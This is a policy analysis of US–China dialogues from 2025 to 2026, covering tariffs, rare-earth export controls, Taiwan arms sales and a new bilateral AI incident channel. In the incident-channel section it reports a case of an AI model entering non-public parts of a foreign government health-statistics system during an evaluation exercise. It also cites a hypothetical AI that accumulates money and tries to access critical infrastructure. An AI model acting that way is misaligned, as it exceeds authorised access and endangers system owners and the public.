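In 2022 China suspended counternarcotics cooperation to punish Washington over Taiwan. In 2025 Trump imposed a tariff on Chinese goods, saying China was doing too little to stop fentanyl. Beijing objected to the tariff but did not announce a halt to cooperation. In July it placed controls on two more fentanyl ingredients, but the tariff stayed at 20 percent until the Busan deal. This gave China a reason to save further steps for a negotiation, where it could get something in return. On November 10, the day the tariff fell, China began requiring licences to export 13 drug-making chemicals to the United States, Canada and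 Mexico.

Neither government suspended **military talks** over tariffs, though the defence chiefs were slow to make contact. The two militaries held maritime talks in Shanghai on April 2 and 3, as Trump announced the reciprocal tariffs, and again in Hawaii in November. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, did not attend the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore at the end of May, where the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the Chinese threat to Taiwan imminent. The two men first spoke on September 9, by video, more than seven months into Trump's term, and met in Kuala Lumpur soon after the Busan summit.

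Climate talks lapsed because the Trump administration lost interest in them. Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement on his first day in office, before he imposed any tariffs, and did not replace Biden's climate envoy. The working group, which Kerry and Xie had taken two years to start, no longer had an American climate policy to discuss.

No official AI talks are known to have taken place in 2025. AI came up in the trade talks only as a commercial and security dispute, over chips, design software and the ownership of TikTok. China's internet regulator, which had sent officials to the Geneva AI talks in 2024, was represented at the Madrid trade talks by its deputy director, who was there to discuss TikTok. Neither government's account of the Busan terms mentions AI risks.

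### More talks, but on fewer subjects

A trade war does not necessarily end dialogue. The 2025 tariffs led the United States and China to hold cabinet-level talks more often than they had in 2024. As in the first trade war, each government needed a deal to get the other's tariffs removed, and this time the 90-day truces also set deadlines.

But the two governments also met so often partly because their agreements kept failing. The London round mostly repaired the Geneva deal, and much of the work in Kuala Lumpur was to undo measures they had taken against each other since Madrid.

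The talks also depended on very few people. Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng led all five ministerial rounds, and none of them was responsible for military accidents or dangerous AI systems. Secretary of State Marco Rubio did not meet Wang Yi in person until July. The economic officials could add another subject if one side offered a concession in return, as they did with fentanyl and TikTok. That approach works better for chemical exports, which a government can restrict in return for a lower tariff, than for safety talks, where both sides need to exchange information whether or not they have a deal.

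Trade disputes could still disrupt other contacts by derailing the leaders' summit. Hegseth and Dong's first meeting and China's new chemical controls both came within two weeks of the Busan summit. If Trump had skipped the summit in October, as he suggested he might, both would probably have been delayed.

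## 2023–2025: rare-earth controls and investigations of US chip firms

Beijing's export restrictions of October 2025 drew on laws it had written over the previous five years, which let it deny foreign companies Chinese materials or customers. Beijing can use these laws to retaliate without halting a dialogue, and some of them affect the chips that AI depends on.

### The legal tools

China's Export Control Law, in effect since December 2020, lets the government require export licences for dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) and refuse those licences on national security grounds. Article 49 of the December 2024 regulations extends the controls to goods made outside China. Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* identifies the October 2025 rare-earth rules as the first practical use of Article 49.

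China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, can bar companies on its unreliable entity list from trading with China or investing there. It added the first companies in February 2023, listing Lockheed Martin and a missile-making subsidiary of Raytheon for selling arms to Taiwan. On October 9, 2025, the day of the new rare-earth rules, MOFCOM listed 14 companies, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*.

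Beijing also uses three procedures that many other countries have. Its market regulator enforces the anti-monopoly law, including the conditions it attaches to merger approvals. MOFCOM can put anti-dumping duties on imports sold in China below their normal price. The internet regulator can review whether a product endangers Chinese networks. Each procedure has its own legal tests, so a case may be justified even when its timing is political.

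### Why refining matters

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemical properties. Their ores are fairly common, but separating the metals takes many rounds of chemical treatment and produces a lot of toxic waste. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A country with its own mine may therefore still depend on Chinese refineries.

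Manufacturers add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium to magnets to help them keep their strength when hot, as in an electric car's motor or a missile. The metal may cost a few dollars, but the factory cannot finish the product without it. China therefore loses little revenue by withholding rare earths and can stop production worth far more.

### The April 2025 licences

On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced the reciprocal tariffs, MOFCOM imposed export licence requirements, effective immediately, on samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025) also covers their alloys and compounds, some magnets, and sputtering targets, the blocks of metal that chip factories use to deposit thin films on silicon wafers. The announcement cites national security and non-proliferation and does not mention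 tariffs. It also does not single out the United States, so exports to Japan and Europe needed licences too.

Exporters had to apply for each sale, and officials had 45 working days to decide. Chinese customs figures show that magnet exports fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week that month, and Suzuki paused production of its Swift car in Japan. Exports rose to about 3,190 tonnes in June, when China promised faster licences at the London talks, but were still well below the previous June's level.

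### The October 2025 rules

MOFCOM issued six notices on October 9. They extended export controls to five more rare earths, refining equipment, battery materials, industrial diamonds and technical help that Chinese citizens give to foreign refineries. The most ambitious, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required foreign companies to get Chinese permission before shipping certain goods from one foreign country to another.

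The notice applied to magnets, sputtering targets and components containing the magnets. A product made abroad needed a licence if listed rare earths from China made up at least 0.1 percent of its value. No minimum applied if the manufacturer had used both Chinese rare earths and Chinese refining or magnet-making technology.

Suppose a Japanese company sells a $2,000 motor for positioning silicon wafers in chip-making machines, and the motor's magnets contain $3 of Chinese dysprosium. The dysprosium is 0.15 percent of the motor's value, which is above the 0.1 percent threshold, so the company would need a Chinese licence to ship the motor to South Korea. With $1.50 of dysprosium, the share would be 0.075 percent, which is below the threshold. If a Dutch company built the original motor into a $500,000 machine, the machine would reach the threshold only if it contained $500 of Chinese rare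 earths. But if the Dutch company later sent a customer the same motor as a spare part, it would need a licence.

Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) compares China's rules with American ones that regulate foreign products containing American parts or made with American technology. The American threshold for parts is usually 10 or 25 percent of a product's content, though some products have no minimum. China also copied the affiliates rule the United States had issued ten days earlier, and would generally refuse licences for sales to subsidiaries at least half owned by a company on its control lists.

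Under Notice 61, MOFCOM would also decide case by case on exports for developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the equipment and materials for producing them. The same applied to exports for research on AI with "potential military uses". This was milder than the rule for military users, whose applications MOFCOM would normally refuse. But much of the most capable AI has potential military uses, and 14-nanometre technology is old enough that the clause covered ordinary phone processors. The notice's word for "foreign" includes Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

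MOFCOM argued that foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users and that the rules would stop this. Its spokesperson called the scope limited and promised to make licensing easier, according to SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025). Concern about military use could explain the ban on military customers, but not such a low threshold for civilian motors. Pillsbury, an American law firm, thought the package might be a response to the affiliates rule and new American blacklistings.

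The threshold was due to take effect on December 1, 2025, but MOFCOM suspended all six notices on November 7, after the Busan summit. Beijing had won the suspension of the affiliates rule without ever applying the threshold.

### The cases against chip companies

Beijing opened four main cases against American chip companies between 2023 and 2025, each after a US measure against Chinese technology.

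| Case | US measure shortly before | Ground Beijing gave |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, March 2023 | Chip export controls of October 2022; blacklisting of the Chinese memory maker YMTC that December | Security risks in Micron's products |
| Nvidia, December 2024 | New chip controls and about 140 blacklistings a week earlier | Breach of conditions on a 2020 merger |
| Analogue chips, September 2025 | More Chinese companies blacklisted the day before | American companies selling below normal prices |
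| Qualcomm, October 2025 | Affiliates rule 11 days earlier | A purchase completed without notifying the regulator |

**Micron** makes memory chips. In May 2023 China's internet regulator said Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator published no technical evidence, which makes this the hardest of the four cases to defend on its legal merits. The ban also helped YMTC, a Chinese chipmaker that competed directly with Micron and that Washington had just blacklisted.

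The case against Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has a firmer basis. In 2020, China's market regulator approved Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of the networking company Mellanox on condition that Nvidia keep competition fair, as JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025) explains. These terms predate Washington's 2022 limits on AI chips. On September 15, 2025, as trade negotiators met in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken them.

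Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that American export controls had required it to offer weaker chips in China, and that the Chinese regulator considered this unfair to customers there. Under the regulator's interpretation of the Chinese conditions, Nvidia could not obey American law without breaking them. Beijing can therefore revive the case whenever Washington tightens its controls.

The analogue-chip case also had a commercial basis. An industry association in Jiangsu province had requested the investigation on July 23, seven weeks before the blacklistings that preceded its launch, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025). According to TrendForce (2025), the complaint alleged that imports of the chips rose 37 percent between 2022 and 2024 while prices fell 52 percent. It also alleged a dumping margin above 300 percent,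 which would mean the normal price was more than four times the price in China.

The fall in prices does not prove dumping. Tom's Hardware's *China launches anti-dumping probe into U.S. analog chips* notes that Texas Instruments, one of the main suppliers, had cut prices in 2023 to defend its Chinese market share, but a worldwide glut was also pushing prices down. Beijing probably had a complaint worth investigating and timed the investigation to its advantage. On October 22, three days before the Kuala Lumpur round, MOFCOM also asked American suppliers for their costs and profits in both countries, according to Bloomberg's *China Seeks Sensitive Data From US Firms in Semiconductor Probe* (2025).

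On the day it opened the dumping case, MOFCOM also began investigating whether American chip restrictions discriminated against China. Both investigations started just before trade talks (Fortune, 2025). The discrimination case was openly about US government policy, so no American company could settle it by changing its prices.

Qualcomm had bought Autotalks, an Israeli company that makes chips for communication between cars. The Chinese regulator said it had told Qualcomm in 2024 to submit the deal for approval, and that Qualcomm had promised to drop the deal but completed it in June 2025. If so, the breach was straightforward, and Beijing could have acted on it without a trade dispute. But it waited four months to act, until the day after it announced the rare-earth rules.

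Beijing can also tell Chinese companies not to buy American chips. Nvidia says that Washington licensed some sales of its H20 chip to China from August 2025 and of the more powerful H200 from February 2026, but that the Chinese government restricted both. In the quarter ending in July 2026, shipments of these chips to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese officials had asked whether the chips contained hidden controls, after Americans discussed adding some to stop smuggling. Nvidia said the chips had no such controls. Whatever their reason, the restrictions make permission to buy American chips a weaker offer in negotiations than Washington might expect.

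### What survived Busan

The White House said after the Busan summit that China would end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain. Nvidia's case was still undecided almost ten months later, and the company was warning investors of possible penalties. It is less clear whether China kept pursuing the analogue-chip case after the summit. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce closes consultation on anti-dumping investigation* dates the closing to November 28, 2025, four weeks after the summit, but MOFCOM may have set that deadline before the summit. The final ruling was due by September 13, 2026, with a possible extension of six months.

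The export controls survived in part, and by late 2026 Beijing was renewing its suspensions for two months at a time.

| Chinese measure | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The six notices of October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
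| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users, from December 2024 | In force |

The April licences matter most for factories. The White House had announced general licences that would each cover many shipments, but Pillsbury found no mention of them in MOFCOM's announcements after the summit. According to Global Rift, exporters still needed case-by-case approval a year later. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials were complaining in November 2026 that magnets arrived too slowly. Beijing can slow supplies by taking longer over applications, without openly breaking the truce.

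MOFCOM extended the suspension of the October rules on November 9, one day before it was due to expire. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the extension as part of a wider pause in tariffs and countermeasures while the two governments negotiated a lasting trade deal. A week later, Washington announced new limits on Chinese access to AI chips. MOFCOM still extended the gallium, germanium and antimony suspension on November 24. A researcher at MOFCOM's think tank called this second extension "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

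### Do these tools protect AI talks?

Beijing arguably now retaliates economically instead of suspending dialogues. A government that can stop a car factory with export controls has less reason to cancel a working group, which the other side is less likely to notice. In May 2023 Beijing banned Micron from critical infrastructure on the same day that Biden predicted a thaw in relations, and four weeks later it hosted Blinken. That July it announced export licensing requirements for gallium and germanium three days before Yellen arrived for talks. In April 2025 it announced similar requirements for rare earths a day after military maritime talks ended in Shanghai. If so, the next quarrel over chips would cost American companies money but would not interrupt the AI dialogue.

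However, Beijing also mostly kept talking during the first trade war, when it lacked most of these tools and retaliated with tariffs. China buys much less from the United States than it sells there, so it runs out of American goods to tax. Export controls and company investigations seem to have replaced some of those tariffs, but they can't have replaced many suspensions of dialogue, because there were few.

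Beijing has added economic penalties to its other responses to disputes over Taiwan. In 2024 it already had the Export Control Law and the unreliable entity list, yet it still suspended arms-control consultations and refused a meeting with US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, citing arms sales to Taiwan. Its newer economic tools therefore give little reason to expect it to spare AI talks in a Taiwan crisis.

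The rare-earth controls and chip investigations may also draw AI further into trade disputes. Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds back new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. Notice 61 gave Chinese licensing officials control over access to rare earths for chip factories and some AI research. The analogue chip case is less closely tied to AI, because those chips go mainly into cars, industrial equipment and ordinary computers. But China was still investigating American trade barriers when the two governments agreed to open AI talks. Xinhua's *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27* (2026) says those barriers include bans on high-tech exports.

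At the Geneva AI meeting in 2024, Chinese officials complained about export controls but had little to offer in return for looser ones. They can now offer steadier supplies of rare earths. That could make the talks more useful to both sides, but could also turn a meeting about dangerous AI systems into another negotiation over chips and magnets. After a technology dispute, the AI dialogue is more likely to continue with trade issues displacing its agenda than to be cancelled.

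## 2026: Taiwan arms sales and the year of summits

In mid-December 2025, seven weeks after Trump and Xi met in Busan, the Trump administration notified Congress that it planned to sell Taiwan about $11 billion in weapons. It was the largest package to date, about 70 percent bigger than the 2008 package that led China to suspend military exchanges. Rocket launchers and self-propelled howitzers made up most of the value.

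### Sanctions and drills, but no suspension

On December 26 China announced sanctions on 20 American defence companies and 10 executives. The sanctions probably cost the companies little, because a 1990 American law already stops them from selling weapons to China. On December 29 and 30, Chinese forces held live-fire drills around Taiwan. The arms package was probably not the only reason for the drills, since Beijing was also in a dispute with Japan, whose prime minister had said in November that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use its own forces.

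Beijing did not announce a halt to any dialogue, although it had suspended the arms-control consultations in 2024 over far smaller sales. It had fewer dialogues left to halt, since the climate and AI talks had lapsed and the arms-control talks had never resumed. Trump was also due to visit Beijing in the spring, and Xi could expect to gain more from that visit than from cancelling another round of maritime talks.

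### The second package

Taiwan was already waiting for another package, worth about $14 billion. It includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and a 360-degree radar, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). Taiwan wants them for the T-Dome, a layered air-defence system it is developing. In May, its parliament passed a $25 billion defence spending bill that should cover the cost. The two packages together would be worth more than the four Washington announced between 2008 and 2015.

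The congressional committees informally cleared the second package in January 2026, according to Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*. Trump then only had to send the formal notification, but he had not done so when he met Xi in Beijing in mid-May. ABC News reported that the United States paused the package after that meeting, where Xi had warned Trump about mishandling Taiwan.

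Trump called the package a "negotiating chip" and said he was holding it in "abeyance". A week after the summit, Taiwan's government said Washington had not told it of any delay (Blanchard and Lee, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*, 2026). In early June Trump said only "We're looking at that" (Taipei Times, *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says*, 2026). He also suggested he would discuss the sale with Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, though no sitting American president is known to have spoken to a Taiwanese one since 1979.

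The administration's official explanation was the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel had started in late February. Officials said in May that they were checking whether American stockpiles were large enough. In September Marco Rubio said that Washington had to balance sales to Taiwan against its own needs, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. arms sales to Taiwan a complex issue, still under review* (2026). The explanation is plausible for Patriot missiles, which American forces need too. But notifying Congress of a sale does not reduce American stocks, and Taiwan might wait years for delivery. Trump's remarks suggest that he was also using the package to bargain with Xi.

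Republicans in Congress wanted the $14 billion Taiwan arms package approved. In early August, Representative Michael McCaul said he expected Trump to submit it soon and that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales (Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026)). Some observers warned that Trump might be "miscalculating" if he tried to use the package to put more pressure on Beijing, according to The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026). In September, four Republicans urged the administration to release more than $15 billion in stalled security assistance to Taiwan before Xi came to Washington.

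By October officials were discussing whether to split the package. An American official said the chances of a split had "gone way up", and officials in Taipei thought smaller sales might upset Beijing less. Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, told parliament he had heard nothing about separate batches, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it has not heard new US arms sales will be* (2026). Some Taiwanese officials said they did not mind how Washington bundled the weapons as long as the weapons arrived.

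Reuters' *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election* (2026) reported that the package was still stalled after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The new majority can pressure Trump to send the notification but cannot send it for him, and he had not sent it by November 9. Older orders were moving ahead, and Koo said in September that the 66 F-16s approved in 2019 were ready for delivery.

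### A threat made before the sale

China's threat to cancel Xi's September trip to Washington became public on September 12, when the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported it. The report, carried by The Straits Times, cited several unnamed people familiar with US–China relations, who said China had called Taiwan a "red line" while preparing for the visit. According to Kyodo, Trump badly wanted the summit because he hoped to show diplomatic achievements before the midterm elections.

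In 2008, 2010 and 2024, China halted talks between officials after Washington announced arms sales. This time, before Washington had announced any sale, China threatened to cancel an upcoming meeting.

Beijing benefits from threatening to suspend talks before a president notifies Congress of an arms sale. After notification, he can hardly withdraw the sale without appearing to give in, so suspending talks can only punish him. If Beijing makes the threat earlier, he only has to delay the sale, which he can do without announcing a decision. Beijing also gives up nothing if the threat works.

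If Xi had carried out the threat, though, he would have lost a White House state dinner and a chance to extend the trade truce, which was due to expire on November 10. Those potential losses made the threat more credible than a threat to cancel talks that Beijing hardly valued.

In 2022 China warned Washington well in advance that a visit by Pelosi would disrupt cooperation, but it did not publicly say which talks it would stop. US presidents had also held back arms sales around summits, as Obama did in 2009. In September 2026 Beijing combined an advance warning with the link between arms sales and summits, naming both the sale it objected to and the meeting it would cancel.

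The threat did not affect the channels already working. One of Kyodo's sources said China was "not hindering dialogue", and the US Treasury and Commerce departments were still negotiating with Beijing. But the two governments were using the leaders' meetings to set up new channels, so cancelling the summit would have delayed those.

Trump did not approve the package, and Xi arrived in Washington as planned. The hold had begun four months before the threat, so the threat cannot have caused it. But the threat may have removed any chance that Trump would approve the sale in the late summer, as McCaul had expected him to.

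### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

The May summit led to a Board of Trade, a new channel for managing commerce between the two countries, but the board was slow to start. The White House said it began operating in the week of the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's commerce ministry said the board first met on November 13, by video, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). A working group on agriculture was due to meet soon afterwards.

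The board has a more definite task than the 2017 economic dialogue had. The two governments have agreed on a framework for reducing tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side, slightly less than Trump's first China tariffs covered in July 2018. The deal was still unfinished after the Shenzhen meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

In Washington the two governments also extended the trade truce by two months, to January 10, 2027. CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026) called the extension "only a short one", and the Busan truce had lasted a year. The short extension gives negotiators another early deadline, and such deadlines kept them meeting in 2025. It also means a large arms sale at almost any time that winter would come just before or after a decision on tariffs and export controls.

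Alongside their September agreement on an AI incident channel, the leaders agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The military agreement did not settle whether a Chinese officer would have permission to answer a call after a collision, which was the difficulty in 2001 and 2023.

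Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit. It was their third meeting that year. Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

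Xi also said that cooperation on drugs, telephone and online fraud, and the repatriation of illegal immigrants had produced good results. China had cut off cooperation in these areas in August 2022.

The leaders still disagreed about how Washington should describe its position on Taiwan. American governments have long said that they do not *support* Taiwan's independence. Beijing wants them to say that they *oppose* it, which would put Washington openly on China's side if Taiwan's voters chose independence. In May Trump moved towards Beijing's wording by saying he was "not looking to have somebody go independent". In September Xi urged him to "maintain the correct position of opposing" independence, as though Trump had already adopted it. Glaser and Munk say Trump "did not take the bait". Even in China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, he used the older wording.

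The fourth meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. The Russian news agency Interfax reported on December 5 that Trump had said in a speech in Florida that Xi would come (*Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде*, 2026). Trump had also announced the September visit before Beijing did, and Xi came.

### Did holding back the weapons keep the talks going?

Ma Chun-wei, a professor at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told ABC News in September that neither government wanted a rupture when two more summits were scheduled that year. He thought they were setting Taiwan aside for a while and that arms sales would eventually continue. Other analysts also expected Washington to wait because of the coming meetings, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026). On this view, Trump delayed the arms sales and in return kept the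 trade truce and got new channels for trade, military crises and AI. Consistent with this, Beijing is not known to have suspended any official dialogue over Taiwan in 2026.

But Beijing had not suspended any dialogue after the $11 billion package either, and it received Trump five months later. In early October 2026 it also tolerated a visit to the United States by Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, and its former president, Tsai Ing-wen. The Chinese embassy said it "firmly opposes" official contacts of this kind, but Xi still greeted Trump at the airport six weeks later. In 1995, by contrast, China recalled its ambassador after Lee Teng-hui visited Cornell while he was still president. Xi seems to have had his own reasons to protect the summits, so Trump may have been able to approve at least part of the second package without losing them.

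Glaser and Munk think the delay has taught Beijing the wrong lesson, that it has a say in when Washington sells weapons, "if not a veto". They also expect that the longer Trump waits to lift the hold, the angrier Beijing will be when he does. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen support them. He said that on Taiwan the United States should "keep doing the right thing and avoid major setbacks". The word "keep" suggests that he approved of what Washington was doing, and its clearest action was withholding the weapons.

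Glaser and Munk want the administration to notify Congress soon, starting with a small part of the package. A smaller sale would give Beijing a less dramatic figure to protest but would not guarantee a mild response, as China's suspension of the arms-control consultations in 2024 showed. Beijing would also have several occasions to react if the $14 billion were split into several notifications.

Beijing's gains were still limited in early December. Trump had not cancelled the package, and he had approved the record one less than a year earlier. Glaser and Munk count three earlier interruptions in arms sales since 2005, the longest from 2011 to 2015. Beijing's main success was getting Trump to wait while a leaders' meeting was scheduled. The Miami meeting is the last of the four planned for 2026, and the trade truce expires less than four weeks after it.

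## 2026: the AI dialogue, the incident channel and their first shock

The United States and China never held a second round of the AI talks they began in Geneva in 2024. When they took up AI again in 2026, they assigned it to the ministers who negotiate tariffs. In September they agreed on a dialogue and on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Seven weeks later the United States tightened its controls on AI chips, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

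### From Beijing to New York

Researchers proposed an AI hotline in Lawfare in June 2024, well before the governments agreed on such a line. They imagined two uses for it. In the first, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants China's army to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the second, an AI system built in a third country starts accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments may have only minutes to act together.

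By spring 2026 both governments were taking such risks more seriously. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, attribute part of the American shift to Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had released only to selected users. The Trump administration then issued an executive order strengthening oversight of the most advanced models. In China, Xi had warned of "technological loss of control", and a 2025 national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

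When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two sides described their plans for AI differently. China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue between the governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected talks on it within four to eight weeks. Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for US–China talks. But the first AI talks Beijing reported came in September, after Bessent's eight weeks had ended in mid-July.

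Bessent held those talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. On September 20, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the world's two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Trade Representative Jamieson Greer stood beside him and announced progress on the Board of Trade. Beijing's account was vaguer, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

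Four days later Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries should each use their strengths in AI and not guard against each other. He proposed continuing the dialogue and working together to prevent misuse. In the same conversation, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he asked Trump to handle Taiwan carefully to lay a solid foundation for "strategic cooperation", and he did not exempt AI from that condition.

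### Two names for one dialogue

The White House published the results late on September 25, and China's cabinet, the State Council, followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
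| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had started calling the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use his term. The Chinese text does not use the term.

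The difference could matter to the incident channel because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If "SI" meant only those systems, the American version of the channel would not cover an accident with an ordinary commercial model. But Trump seems to use the term for AI in general, in which case the two texts have the same scope. He said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

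The two texts overlap more than they differ. Both limit the dialogue to exchanging views, and neither commits a government to act on the risks discussed. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### A line without published rules

In a speech on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. The channel would let either country "promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models", according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain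 Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects.

Most of the practical details were still undisclosed in mid-November. The table compares them with the design that Elmgren and Koh proposed before the September agreement. Both work on international strategy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

| Question | What the governments have disclosed | Proposal by Elmgren and Koh |
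|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | No formal announcement; Bessent and He negotiated the channel | State Department; China's foreign ministry or its internet regulator |
| What counts as an incident? | A "serious" one, with no threshold | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Who staffs the line? | Undisclosed | Diplomats, with technical staff from the agencies that test or regulate AI models |
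| What follows an alert? | Undisclosed | A voluntary exchange of technical facts, without assigning blame |

Whether one government must tell the other about an AI incident depends on the reporting threshold. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Washington would probably not have to tell Beijing about this under Elmgren and Koh's definition, since nobody was in danger, but it might under Bessent's looser wording, because a model entered a foreign government's system without permission. If a similar intrusion happened in China, Chinese officials would certainly want to be told quickly.

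According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a government that heard nothing about an incident might take it for an attack. He pointed to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, and said that the United States and China still had no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond.

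Beijing apparently wants firmer rules than the American researchers do. In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster CCTV, interviewed people close to the talks for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. One person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said time had been very short in September, so the two governments had left specific questions for November. The account said the governments should first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. It also called for more countries to have a say.

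Elmgren and Koh instead recommend a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, which would be easier for both governments to accept. There is a good argument for the Chinese version, because a government has reasons to stay quiet about an embarrassing accident at one of its leading companies. But penalties would create a new source of disputes. If Beijing suspected that Washington had hidden an incident, it could suspend the AI dialogue over a breach of the dialogue's own rules, even without a quarrel over Taiwan or trade.

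Neither September text mentions controls on advanced chips, and neither government has publicly explained the omission. A likely reason is that at the Geneva meeting, Chinese officials quickly turned to export controls and the Americans had nothing to offer. Leaving chips to the trade negotiators keeps that dispute off the AI agenda. Elmgren and Koh expect Washington to worry that China will ask for concessions in return for taking part. They think the best protection is for both governments to believe they need the channel about equally.

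### The tariff negotiators take charge

On October 8 a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the "competent department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. A foreign ministry official had led the Chinese delegation in 2024, so her answer suggests that the ministry had lost the lead.

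The commerce ministry is one candidate. CCTV reported on September 24 that the ministry had announced the first AI dialogue together with the results of the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent and He Lifeng lead those talks too. In a November speech, Bessent also grouped the AI dialogue with the Board of Trade and a new Board of Investment, which deals with access for American companies and predictable treatment for Chinese ones.

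This gives the AI talks some advantages. Bessent and He report to leaders who want results from them, and the two meet often, so they can discuss AI at meetings they would hold anyway. Beijing also spared trade talks when it suspended other cooperation over Taiwan in 2022, so the AI talks may be safer with the economic officials than on their own.

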